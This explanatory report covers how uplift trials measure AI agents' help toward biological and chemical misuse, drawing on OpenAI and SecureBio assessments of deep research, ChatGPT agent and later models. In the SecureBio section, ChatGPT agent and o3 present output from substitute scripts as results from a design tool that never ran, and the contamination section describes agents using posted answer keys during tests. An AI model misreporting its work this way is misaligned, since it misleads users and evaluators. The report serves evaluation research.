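# Deep-research agents and human-agent teams in biological and chemical misuse uplift trials

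## How an uplift trial works and what an agent changes in it

An uplift trial compares how well people with and without an AI system do the same task, graded the same way. In biology and chemistry, such trials test whether a model would help someone do more of the work toward a weapon than they could with the internet alone. The results bear on how a developer releases and safeguards the model. Since 2025, trials have increasingly tested agents, which are systems that choose and carry out many steps toward a goal, using tools such as search and code, without a person directing each step. An agent can do much of the participants' task by itself, so a high score in the group with AI may reflect the help people got from the agent, or it may mostly reflect the agent's own work.

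The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several uses. RAND, a research organisation, applies it to any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful real-world tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes between one model version and the next, with no people in the comparison. In a trial, uplift is how much better people do on a task with the AI than with the comparison resources, usually the internet alone. The difference can be zero or negative, which is why Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "human uplift study" a misnomer.

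### The basic design

Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use stand-ins. Some trials use novices, whom *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) defines as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Others use trained biologists who have never worked on weapons. A gain in one population does not carry over to the other. Attackers' motivation is also hard to reproduce, since the threat often involves persistent people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, suggests pay that fits participants' skills, with bonuses for reaching milestones.

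The researchers then randomly assign each participant to a group, or arm. The treatment arm gets the AI under test and the control arm does not. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average in knowledge and diligence, so a difference in their mean scores comes from the AI. This works less well with ten people than with hundreds, because chance can put the better biologists in one arm.

Uplift trials in this field often have small groups. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists only one trial across seven AI companies, Anthropic's test of its model Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

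The control arm gets the internet because an attacker would have it anyway, but the internet now contains a good deal of AI. Search engines put AI summaries above their results, so Zhang and colleagues had control participants use a search tab without them. Some developers go further and define the control as the online resources of 2023. Control participants may also cheat. If they secretly use a chatbot at home, their scores rise and the measured uplift shrinks. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted these trials with drug trials, where the control group probably cannot get the drug.

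Researchers cannot ask participants to make a weapon, so they assign a proxy task, which is safer but requires some of the same knowledge or skill. In a laboratory, the task may involve a harmless organism or a routine procedure. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which participants attempted a complex procedure common in biological research, either with ChatGPT o1 and the internet or with the internet only. The pilot was too small to yield a statistically significant result. A paper task may be a written plan, a protocol or a set of difficult questions. Many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues consulted found paper tasks "highly dubious" as stand-ins for a real attempt.

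A trial can overstate or understate real uplift. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that it overstates uplift if the proxy is too simple, or if the researchers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It understates uplift if participants have only days to do what an attacker would have months to do. Text-based trials also miss the physical skill that people acquire only by doing the work.

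Graders score every submission against the same rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain and assigns points to each item. The researchers blind the graders by removing identifying details and shuffling the order, so graders do not know which arm produced a submission. Participants do know whether they have an AI, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from people trying harder, or expecting more, because they have one.

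In trials of their own models, developers often use a helpful-only version, a test version with its refusal training removed or reduced. A released model may refuse a participant's question or give a harmless but useless answer, and a low score would then reflect the safeguards more than the model's ability. A helpful-only trial therefore estimates what the model could contribute if its safeguards failed, rather than what an ordinary user gets from the product.

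### Three ways of giving people an AI

With a plain chat model, the participant asks a question, reads the answer and thinks of the next question. The participant also breaks the task into parts, notices what is missing, decides which answers to trust and writes the final document, so skill with chatbots matters a great deal. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who works at an AI company, expected little uplift in a complete novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might get quite different results six months later.

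A chat model with search looks up pages before it answers, so it does some of the participant's reading and fact-finding. The participant still decides the order of work and assembles the product. Anthropic gave its model search and research tools in the uplift trials it reported for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The line between this arrangement and the next is blurry because one question to a model with good research tools can set off a long chain of searches.

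An agent takes a goal and returns a finished product. The clearest case is a deep-research agent, which plans and runs a long series of searches, reads the sources and writes a report. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which reports the company's safety tests of one such agent, describes a system that changes course as it finds new information, reads the user's files, and writes and runs code to analyse data. The model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. The participant still states the goal, supplies background, checks the draft, sends it back with objections and decides when to stop. A careful participant might rewrite half of the draft while a tired one might submit it untouched, and the trial would count both in the same arm.

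Some trials mix these arrangements. Participants in the treatment arm of Zhang and colleagues' trial had several chat models and Google's Gemini Deep Research, which was limited to one request an hour. Researchers cannot separate the chat models' contribution from the agent's using such an arm's mean score alone. They would also need the logs and a record of how much of the AI's output people changed before submitting it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that earlier reporting standards give no guidance on recording the AI's degree of autonomy or the changes people made to its output.

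### Four scores and three differences

Four mean scores on the same task and the same rubric are enough to describe the problem:

- H is the mean score of people with the internet alone.
- C is the mean score of people with a chat model.
- T is the mean score of people with an agent.
- A is the mean score of the agent alone, over several runs without a participant.

In a trial scored on a rubric where more points are better, every participant has two possible scores, one with the agent and one without it, but the trial measures only one of them. Uplift is the average difference between the two. Because participants are randomly assigned, the control arm's mean is a fair estimate of what the treatment arm would have averaged without the agent, so the difference between the arms' means, T − H, estimates the uplift.

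That difference splits in two ways:

T − H = (C − H) + (T − C)

T − H = (A − H) + (T − A)

In the first equation, C − H is the gain from having a chat model, and T − C is the further gain from agency (replacing the chat model with an agent), provided both use the same underlying model. If the agent runs on a newer model, T − C also includes the gain from that model. Comparing two groups that both use AI does not require a control arm without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports such a comparison from AI research, in which the evaluation group randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours of active work on the same programming task. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. METR varied the model, whereas a measurement of T − C would hold the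 model fixed and compare chat with an agent.

In the second equation, A − H is the agent's lead over people who have only the internet, and T − A is the person's contribution to the joint product. Most trials have no agent-alone arm, so they cannot report either difference. An agent-alone arm needs the same instructions, time limit and graders as T, and preferably the same harness. It also needs a task whose answers are not online, since an agent that finds the answer key will score well without the ability being tested. Even then, A probably understates what the agent can do. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound because better prompts, longer runs or a different harness could improve performance. Getting a model's best performance in this way is called elicitation.

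If A equals T, the participants added nothing on average. Some may have fixed the agent's mistakes while others introduced new ones. If A exceeds T, the participants lowered the score, perhaps by overruling correct work, using the agent too little or running out of time. In both cases the uplift T − H can still be large and real, but it doesn't show that the agent made people more capable, because someone who forwarded the agent's draft unread would have done as well or better.

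This result is common in research on people and AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) separated "augmentation", where the combination beats the person alone (T > H), from "synergy", where it beats both the person alone and the AI alone (T > H and T > A). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the better of the two working alone. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence, and the studies cover many kinds of task. In biology, Zhang and colleagues also found that models alone often outscored the novices using them.

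### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a trial has ten participants in each arm and ten runs of the agent alone. Graders score each submission by points earned out of 100 and by serious errors out of a possible 20. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Points (higher is better) | Errors (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H, people with the internet | 30 | 12 |
| C, people with a chat model | 42 | 9 |
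| T, people with an agent | 55 | 6 |
| A, the agent alone | 61 | 5 |
| Uplift, T − H | +25 | −6 |
| Gain from agency, T − C | +13 | −3 |
| Person's contribution, T − A | −6 | +1 |

The agent raised participants' scores by 25 points, and about half of that gain came from agency. Yet the participants finished 6 points below the agent working alone. If the agent had scored 40 alone, the uplift would still have been 25 points, but the participants would have added 15 points to the agent's own score, and the trial would have measured help to a person in the ordinary sense.

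In the error column, negative numbers mean better performance. An uplift of −6 means six fewer errors, and a contribution of +1 means that people left one more error in the product than the agent did by itself. Lower scores are also better on the main rubric in Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, which counts critical failures, errors that would each make the whole procedure fail. Vaccaro and colleagues multiply such differences by −1 before pooling them, so that a positive number always means better performance.

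Ten per arm is also very few. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval around each difference in the points column extends about 14 points either way. The uplift of 25 is clearly above zero, but the interval for the gain from agency just includes zero, and the person's contribution could be between −20 and +8.

### Why the larger of T and A matters for risk

An attacker with access to an agent can work alongside it or give it the whole task. Someone assessing risk therefore wants the larger of T and A, or the smaller if the score counts errors. In the invented example, the relevant gain over internet access alone is 61 − 30, or 31 points, but a trial without an agent-alone arm would have reported 25.

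A is also worth looking at because it depends much less on the user than T does. T depends on who the participants are, so a trial with PhD biologists doesn't show what a novice would achieve. For A, the user only has to pass on the task. When A matches or exceeds T, a lack of expertise is no longer much of a barrier to that piece of work, at least if an unskilled person can state the task as clearly as the researchers did.

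The larger of the two is still an imperfect guide. An attacker may not know which way of working is better, and a novice may not recognise a good draft. Picking the higher of two noisy averages also tends to overestimate the true value. If T and A were truly equal in the example above, the higher measured mean would exceed the true value by almost three points on average. The comparison also applies mainly to work that ends in a document or computer file. At a laboratory bench, a person has to do the physical work, and an agent without a robot has no score of its own.

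## OpenAI's deep research, February 2025: an agent assessed without a participant trial

In February 2025 OpenAI published its safety tests of deep research and rated the agent's biological and chemical risk without running an uplift trial. The agent answered questions by itself, and OpenAI compared the agent's scores with those of earlier models and human experts. These tests provide something like A, the score of the agent alone, but no T and no proper H.

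Deep research ran on an early version of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The company trained it for web research by reinforcement learning. The model attempted research tasks, another model graded its answers against a known solution or a rubric, and training made the behaviour that earned high grades more likely.

OpenAI tested two versions of deep research, each with and without browsing. The "pre-mitigation" version lacked the added safety training and was never released in a product, so it served much the same purpose as a helpful-only model. Users got the "post-mitigation" version.

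### Six sets of questions

The test closest to an attacker's work consisted of long-form questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI wrote the questions and rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work. Another model graded the answers, after OpenAI had checked its grading against a biosecurity expert's. The pre-mitigation version scored above 20% on every stage even without browsing, while the launched version reliably refused to answer. OpenAI thought the test was close to saturation, when it no longer distinguishes better models from worse ones.

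Four of the other five tests cover laboratory work, and the fifth (WMDP) covers hazardous knowledge in general. The table gives the best score reported for either version of deep research.

| Test | Questions | Deep research | Compared with | Gain from browsing | Online before the test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350, multiple choice | 62% | average human, 40% | some | no |
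| BioLP-bench | 800, short answer | above 38.4% | experts, 38.4% | 2 points | yes |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108, short answer | 28% | median expert, 42% | 1 point | in an earlier form |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | multiple choice | 72% | 80th-percentile expert, 63% | 4 points | no |
| WMDP biology | 1,520, multiple choice | 90% | OpenAI's o1 model, 86% | 3 points | yes |

Deep research did much better on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones. It beat the 80th-percentile PhD expert on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up in the lab and rarely write down. On ProtocolQA, where it had to work out what had gone wrong in a faulty protocol without being given options, it scored well below the median of 19 PhD scientists. The tests also differ in content, so the format may not explain the whole gap, but the open-ended test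 is closer to what a person in a laboratory would ask.

OpenAI also had specialists from Signature Science, a national security contractor, probe the pre-mitigation version of the model for ideas about novel threats. They saw a "meaningful uplift" over o1, but this was only a comparison between models. None of their 31 scenarios reached a high or critical risk level, and the model could not produce ideas that were both new and technically feasible. A different group of experts, after limited use of the agent, judged that it would not fully enable the average novice.

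### What "Medium" and "on the cusp" rest on

OpenAI rated the agent Medium because it could "help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat". The next level, High, required meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. Under OpenAI's rules at the time, only a model rated Medium or lower after safety training could be released. The company added that several of its biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of giving novices such help, and that it expected them to reach the High level in the near future.

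No novice took any of these six tests, and no expert used the agent to plan anything in them, so both statements are judgements based on question scores and expert opinion.

If an agent cannot answer a question that a specialist has framed carefully, a novice is unlikely to get the answer out of it, so a low score with good elicitation is fairly strong evidence against uplift. A high score is weaker evidence for uplift. The specialist who wrote the question knew which details to include, but a novice whose experiment has failed may leave out the important detail or not notice the failure. The novice also has to tell good advice from bad, and the agent's answers on ProtocolQA were wrong far more often than right. The novice must then do the hands-on work, which no question set covers. A correct answer also gives no uplift if the same person would have found it with a search engine.

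The expert baselines don't show where the threshold lies either. GPT-4o, an older chat model, already scored higher on the virology test than the average human, whose score OpenAI later put at 40%. If beating that baseline meant that a model could give novices meaningful help, models would have reached the threshold well before deep research.

So "on the cusp" is a poor measurement and is best read as a forecast, a reasonable one for a company deciding when to prepare safeguards. In August 2025, after half a year of further question tests, OpenAI still wrote that GPT-5 "remains on the cusp" and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help novices. By then, however, OpenAI had begun to treat new models as High, starting with ChatGPT agent in July.

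### How browsing contaminates a test

Deep research also raised a problem that earlier models without web access did not have. It could look up the answers to test questions online. Suppose researchers publish a set of biology questions with the answers, and a developer removes the set from its training data so that the model does not memorise it. During the test, the agent can still search for a question's most distinctive phrases, find a copy of the dataset or a forum discussing the question, and submit the answer given there. Its score then rises even though it has not worked out the answer.

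This is browsing contamination, and cleaning the training data cannot prevent it, because the answer reaches the model during the test. Even a test released after the model finished training is vulnerable once somebody posts the answers. Many cases are less clear than a copied answer. OpenAI describes attempts in which the model came across part of a solution without looking for one, and others in which it looked for a solution but found one to a different problem, which OpenAI does not count as contamination.

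The size of the effect varies widely. Han, Mankikar and colleagues studied Perplexity's search agents in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. For about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many subjects, the agents retrieved a copy with answers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In one case an agent dropped its own calculation in favour of the published answer. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%, which would lower the score on the whole test by at most half a percentage point. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the effect also depends on the search tool.

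Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, followed an open agent, Tongyi Deep Research, step by step through six sets of medical questions. On one set, the agent's current answer was right 8% of the time just before it found a page with the solution and 90% of the time just after. They report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, on 149 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure is probably too high, because by their own count the agent found an explicit answer to only three of those questions, which could add two points at most.

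Finding the answers doesn't always change the score much, either. Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Deep Research 100 medical exam questions, and for 60 of them it visited pages containing both the question and the answer. It got 99% right with search and 97% without.

The largest effect in OpenAI's own tests was in cybersecurity, where models try to break into deliberately vulnerable systems and retrieve a hidden string. People often post write-ups of these exercises online. With browsing, deep research succeeded in 56.8% of attempts at university-level exercises and 29.6% at professional-level ones. These rates fell to 39% and 17.7% after OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online. The lower rates were within the margin of error of the scores without browsing, so most of the apparent benefit of the web came from other people's solutions. The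 corrected figures may be a little low, since some of the removed attempts might have succeeded anyway.

The biology scores changed much less. On the three tests with some online exposure, browsing added between one and three points, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect. That seems right for this agent, though a gain from leaked answers and a loss from distracting pages could also have offset each other. OpenAI did later lower a ProtocolQA score. It had reported 43% for a helpful-only o3 with browsing, just above the median expert's 42%. In July 2025, OpenAI noted that the score had fallen after "further decontamination efforts", which left every model on the chart below the median expert.

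### Blocked sites, classifiers and unpublished tests

OpenAI proposed blocking sites that hold the answers, building classifiers to estimate how much contamination remains, and writing new tests that aren't online. By August 2025 it was using all three. On ProtocolQA, OpenAI filtered blocked domains out of GPT-5's search results, ran a classifier over the records of each browsing session to flag cheating, and had people review every flagged session.

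A blocklist covers only the copies its makers know about. Han and colleagues point out that anyone with access to a restricted dataset can upload it again, and their agents seemed to find useful material on many other sites. A list of approved sources can also fail. One commercial agent in Wang and colleagues' study appeared to search curated sources such as PubMed, the database of biomedical papers. It retrieved no answers to the medical exam questions, but it found the answers 78% of the time on a test made from PubMed articles.

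Someone therefore has to read the logs. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses several AI reviewers to flag suspicious test runs and then has people check the flagged runs. It found that the AI reviewers did better when given the intended solution. Evaluators can only do this kind of review if they can see the agent's searches, and commercial agents often return just a report and a list of links.

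Unpublished tests are the cleanest remedy for contamination. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write down protocols they had used themselves, and to change at least several steps in any protocol taken from a publication. The scientists wrote three questions for each of 52 protocols. Twelve other experts took the test, and the 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. In 2026 OpenAI described another laboratory test, for its life-science model GPT-Rosalind-5.5, as "proprietary and thus uncontaminated".

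*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that keeping a test private blocks only one route to contamination. If the questions were based on published papers, a model may have learned the answers from those papers without seeing the test. TroubleshootingBench addresses this by altering the protocols, which goes further than hiding the questions. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are good.

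### Why a trial with participants is different

A person planning an attack would look things up, so if an agent finds a useful paper and the participant's plan improves, a trial ought to count that as real uplift. For Angulo and colleagues, contamination depends on the claim that a score supports. Access to information is a problem only if it lets the system reach the score by some route other than the claimed ability. Looking up the fault in a protocol undermines the claim that a model can find the fault by reasoning, but not the claim that people with an agent write better plans than people with a search engine.

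A published answer key is different because an attacker would have nothing like it. A trial's rubric, a model answer or a post by an earlier participant exists only because of the trial. A participant who builds a submission around the rubric has learned what the graders want, which may have little to do with what would work.

Researchers can cut off the internet in a test of reasoning and lose little. In an uplift trial, though, a long blocklist would remove pages that a real user could read, so the result would understate how much the agent helps. CAISI similarly says of testing in general that full internet access is, for some tasks, the most realistic way to find the upper limit of what a model can do. A trial should block the answer key and as little else as possible, in both arms.

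The control arm also has the internet and may find the same key, but the effects on the two arms generally don't cancel out. Take the invented scores from the previous section, 30 points for people with the internet and 55 for people with an agent, and suppose that anyone who finds the key scores 90. If 10% of the control arm and 30% of the treatment arm find it, the means become 36 and 65.5, and the measured uplift rises from 25 points to 29.5. An agent that runs hundreds of searches could easily produce such an imbalance. If 30% of both arms find it, the means are 48 and 65.5, and the uplift falls to 17.5, because finding the key adds more points to a control participant's score. Researchers therefore need the browsing records of both arms to tell whether a leak raised or lowered the measured uplift.

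## ChatGPT agent, July 2025: experts work with the agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and treated it as High in biology and chemistry, the first of its models to get that rating. This time, people worked with the agent before release. Seven specialists used a helpful-only version for a few hours each. Eight staff of SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, ran their own assessment. People without a biology background also took short quizzes with and without the safeguarded product. Only the quizzes had a comparison group, and OpenAI used them to check its safeguards rather than to measure what the agent could do.

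### One product from four parts

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a model from the same family as o3 that had four sets of tools. Like deep research, it could run long chains of searches and write reports. It could carry out tasks on websites through a remote visual browser taken from Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent. It could also run code and analyse data in a terminal with limited network access, and use connectors to read a user's files in services such as Google Drive.

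Deep research returned a report and left the user to act on it. ChatGPT agent could find a paper, fetch and analyse a dataset, and fill in a form on a website, all from one request. It was supposed to ask for confirmation before steps such as a purchase, so part of the user's job became approving them.

OpenAI's threshold for High was meaningful help to a novice in creating severe biological harm, and the company wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could give such help. Its question sets added little evidence, since the agent scored no higher than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, and its ProtocolQA score was OpenAI's best so far but still below the median expert's. OpenAI argued instead that earlier models were already "on the cusp" and that several gains, each of which looked minor, could together carry a model over the threshold. A month earlier, OpenAI's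 head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had said that the company expected some successors of o3 to reach the High level (Fortune, 2025). He was mainly worried about people replicating threats that experts already know well.

This precaution is sensible when no test could show that a model has crossed the threshold. If every gain is too small to trigger a decision, a company that waits for clear evidence may wait too long. The precaution was also easier to take in July than in February, when a High rating would have blocked release. By July, OpenAI could release a High model with suitable safeguards, which for this agent included refusal training, automated monitoring of all its traffic and account bans. The rating provides very little information, though, about how much this agent would help a novice.

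### Seven specialists, three to five hours each

The seven specialists had backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity. They tried the helpful-only agent on knowledge tasks, such as retrieving information and troubleshooting, and on agentic tasks, such as operating biological design software. They then completed a survey on how well the agent did, how much it would help different kinds of user, and how it compared with other models and resources they knew.

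On average, the experts rated the agent's success at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. It did best on the knowledge tasks, where OpenAI describes its performance as close to a subject-matter expert's. It was weaker on the agentic tasks, possibly because of incomplete responses and technical glitches.

The specialists expected the largest gains for graduate students and for researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience and judgement. They thought the agent might compress days of research into minutes for these people. An undergraduate who knew some biology would still need practical skills and the ability to judge the answers. The agent also still gave wrong details that could make a semi-experienced person waste months of work and thousands of dollars. The specialists worried most about a resourceful novice who was willing to persist.

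These are informed opinions about uplift, but nobody measured it. A rating of 7.7 is consistent with a large uplift, none or even a negative one, depending on how well the same specialists would have done with a search engine. They compared the agent with other resources in the survey, but from memory, without repeating the tasks. For novices, they had to imagine the scores both with and without the agent.

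It is hard to say whether such guesses are too high or too low. Specialists know what to ask and which answers to reject, so the agent probably performs better for them than it would for a beginner, and they barely notice errors that they correct in seconds. But they may also hold the agent's answers to professional standards and underrate how far a patient amateur could get with imperfect advice.

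The average is also based on only seven ratings. OpenAI did not publish their standard deviation, but if it were 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 1.4 points either side of the average. The sessions totaled between 21 and 35 hours, far less than in OpenAI's threat model, in which an attacker uses the agent for weeks or months.

OpenAI could have roughly measured uplift for experts, though not for novices, with the same seven people. Each could have done half of the tasks with the agent and half with only a search engine, in random order, and a grader who did not know which tool had been used could have scored the results. A novice version would need a harmless proxy task, because otherwise beginners would be asked to learn about real threats from an agent that never refuses.

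In the expert sessions, the specialists noticed that some of the agent's errors would be expensive, which a tally of right and wrong answers would not have revealed. Such observations can help researchers choose tasks for a trial and decide which mistakes to penalise heavily in its rubric.

### Quizzes for people who were not biologists

The same system card does include a controlled comparison using novices. OpenAI first tested the method on experienced red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) who had no biosafety background. It then had a vendor recruit contractors trained in technical fields other than biology. Participants spent at least a day getting used to the agent, then took two 60-minute quizzes on different biological threats, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions. They took one quiz with search engines and other resources but no language model, and the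 other with ChatGPT agent.

| | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiz A | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 ± 9.0 |
| Quiz B | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 ± 12.2 |

The last column is calculated from OpenAI's averages and 95% intervals, assuming that different people took each quiz with and without the agent, as the design implies. Both differences are compatible with no effect. OpenAI tested whether the effect was larger than 0.6 standard deviations and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. High p-values usually show very little, but these count against an effect that large, because testing whether the effect was smaller than 0.6 standard deviations would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01. A moderate effect remains possible, especially on Quiz A, where the interval extends to almost 15 points.

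The participants used a pre-release version of the normal product, with its safeguards on. The agent may have added little because it refused to give the useful details, or because it could not have helped much in an hour. A third group using a helpful-only agent on a harmless task of similar difficulty would help to separate these explanations. The time limit probably matters too, since an hour for 10 to 15 long answers leaves four to six minutes for each, which is not much for an agent whose strength is long research. OpenAI does not say whether it assigned people to conditions at random.

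OpenAI presented the result as "additional reassurance" about its safeguards and acknowledged that the exercise was an imperfect proxy for real conditions. That framing is fair, because the quizzes measured T − H for a safeguarded agent over one hour, while the High threshold concerns how much the agent could help a novice who had more time and met no refusals.

### SecureBio's ten literature questions

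SecureBio's eight staff members also used a helpful-only version of the agent through the ordinary ChatGPT interface, entering selected questions by hand. "Hard" questions were those that o3 got right at most three times in ten, and "control" questions were those that o3 and other leading models always got right. At least one human expert had answered each question correctly.

| Question set | Subject | Questions | ChatGPT agent compared with o3 |
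| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | practical virology | 15 hard, 10 control | about level |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | work with high-risk pathogens | 5 hard, 5 control | lower |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | general laboratory methods | 5 hard, 5 control | lower |
| World-Class Biology | very rare expertise | 10 that need a thorough literature search | 4 right, against an average of 1.5 |

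The World-Class Biology questions required information from a single publication or a particular set of publications. The agent answered 4 of the 10 correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. With so few questions, chance could plausibly explain the difference. An agent with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, which was o3's average, would get four or more right about one time in twenty.

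SecureBio also chose questions that o3 usually gets wrong. A model with different weaknesses would tend to beat o3 on such a set even if the two were equally good overall. But the hard virology questions went through the same kind of selection, and the agent failed on those just as o3 did. This makes it more likely that the agent's searching produced the gain on the literature questions. It is less clear how much of the gain came from agency, because OpenAI does not say whether o3 could search the web in these runs. If it could not, part of the gain came from just having a search tool.

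Two of SecureBio's virologists, with six and ten years of experience with dangerous human viruses, also questioned the agent for about ten hours. They found that it gave accurate citations and links more often than earlier models, which made obscure papers easier to reach. They could also "stack" requests, getting background, experimental design and practical advice from a single multi-part prompt. An agent that handles the whole request could help a novice who does not know how to divide up the work. However, the virologists already knew the parts of the work, so their sessions cannot show whether a novice could write a good enough prompt to get this help.

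### The agent that began answering after one step

The two lower results in the table may have little to do with the agent's knowledge, because the product seemed to change while SecureBio was working through those question sets. The agent had been searching, reasoning and running code over many steps, but it began answering after a single step of reasoning, usually about 15 seconds long, and its scores fell below o3's.

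The product tested as ChatGPT agent was more or less no longer an agent, so its results on those 20 questions do not show that ChatGPT agent was worse than o3 at laboratory biology. They also do not set an upper limit on ChatGPT agent's ability, which is what a risk assessor would want.

A change like this could distort results more in a trial with participants, which may run for weeks. In the invented example from the first section, participants score 30 points with the internet, 42 with a chat model and 55 with an agent. If the agent started answering in one step halfway through the trial and became no more useful than the chat model, the treatment arm's mean would fall to 48.5 and the measured uplift would fall from 25 points to 18.5, which is not correct for either version of the agent. Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, because the change affects only the arm with the AI.

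Researchers can prevent this if the developer freezes the model, the harness and the tools for the length of the trial. Outsiders using a public interface can't do that, but they can record how many steps and how much time each answer took, and repeat a few fixed questions every day. SecureBio's control questions would suit this well, because leading models always get them right, so a sudden failure points to a fault in the set-up.

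SecureBio's scores for GPT-5.5 on World-Class Biology show a smaller discrepancy that is easier to miss. In April 2026, SecureBio scored a pre-release version of the model at 53%. Two months later, its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* put GPT-5.6 Sol at 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies roughly 59% for GPT-5.5. A later version of GPT-5.5, another harness or a different treatment of refusals could explain the six-point gap, but the gap is two-thirds as large as the improvement SecureBio reported between the two models.

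SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a better record of a later change. SecureBio tested an early variant with OpenAI's external biology filters off, and it refused only 2.1% of requests on one hazardous agent task. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. A week after SecureBio shared its preliminary findings, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. SecureBio published both results under separate labels, so readers can tell which score belongs to which version.

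### Results from a tool that never ran

SecureBio also asked ChatGPT agent to generate protein sequences with a specialised design tool. The agent could not install or run the tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as results from the real tool. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures.

Someone who knows the software might notice that the usual files were missing or that the values looked odd. A novice would see a finished result and could spend weeks on worthless follow-up work. This makes misuse less likely to succeed, and it fits the seven specialists' view that the agent's errors could cause serious setbacks. But it is not a dependable protection, because SecureBio describes only one task, so how often the problem occurs is unknown, and a later model may get the tool to run.

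Such a result would also distort scores in a trial. If a rubric gave points for including a designed sequence, the treatment arm and the agent working alone would both get credit for invented output, unless the graders reran the tool or read the agent's logs. If the graders had to check that the output was genuine, an expert who caught the invented output would have an advantage over the agent alone, while a novice who passed the draft on would add nothing. Part of the difference between expert and novice users may lie in this kind of checking, so a specialist's good experience with an agent is a weak guide to a novice's.

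Model answers still needed checking in April 2026. In its test of GPT-5.5, SecureBio found the model more likely than o3 to answer that it did not know something. But the model also misread a publication, repeated the false conclusion when an expert pressed it, and dropped it only after the expert pointed out the error.

### OpenAI's practice in 2026

OpenAI continued to rely on question sets, tests of the agent working alone and specialists' impressions. For GPT-5.5, three SecureBio staff with PhDs, and no novices, spent about 22 hours talking with two pre-release versions. They judged that the model's tendency to withhold practical detail "likely limits uplift for novice actors" but that the model might still help experienced ones.

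OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of organisations in June 2026. SecureBio's biologists tried a helpful-only version and reported "meaningful expert uplift" on dual-use tasks (work with both legitimate and harmful uses). They added that human input remained necessary because the model was limited in judgement and perspective. In the notation of the first section, they believed that experts with the agent would outperform both experts without it (T > H) and the agent alone (T > A). They may well be right, but the published summary gives no scores for either comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High in biology and chemistry.

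The case for a trial with experts is perhaps strongest for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life-science model that OpenAI trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and offers only to approved organisations. Its users are qualified scientists, and a trial could measure how much more they can do with it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports six automated biology evaluations and no participant trial. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026), which covers the model's successor, lists eight biology evaluations, all question sets or prediction tasks for the model.

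OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is unusually open about the missing evidence. OpenAI based its High rating mainly on four question sets. Astra passed the threshold on three, two of which OpenAI described as possibly saturated. The company also cited "previous wet-lab uplift studies" but did not give their results in the biology assessment. It wrote that further studies of this kind "may ultimately change" the High rating.

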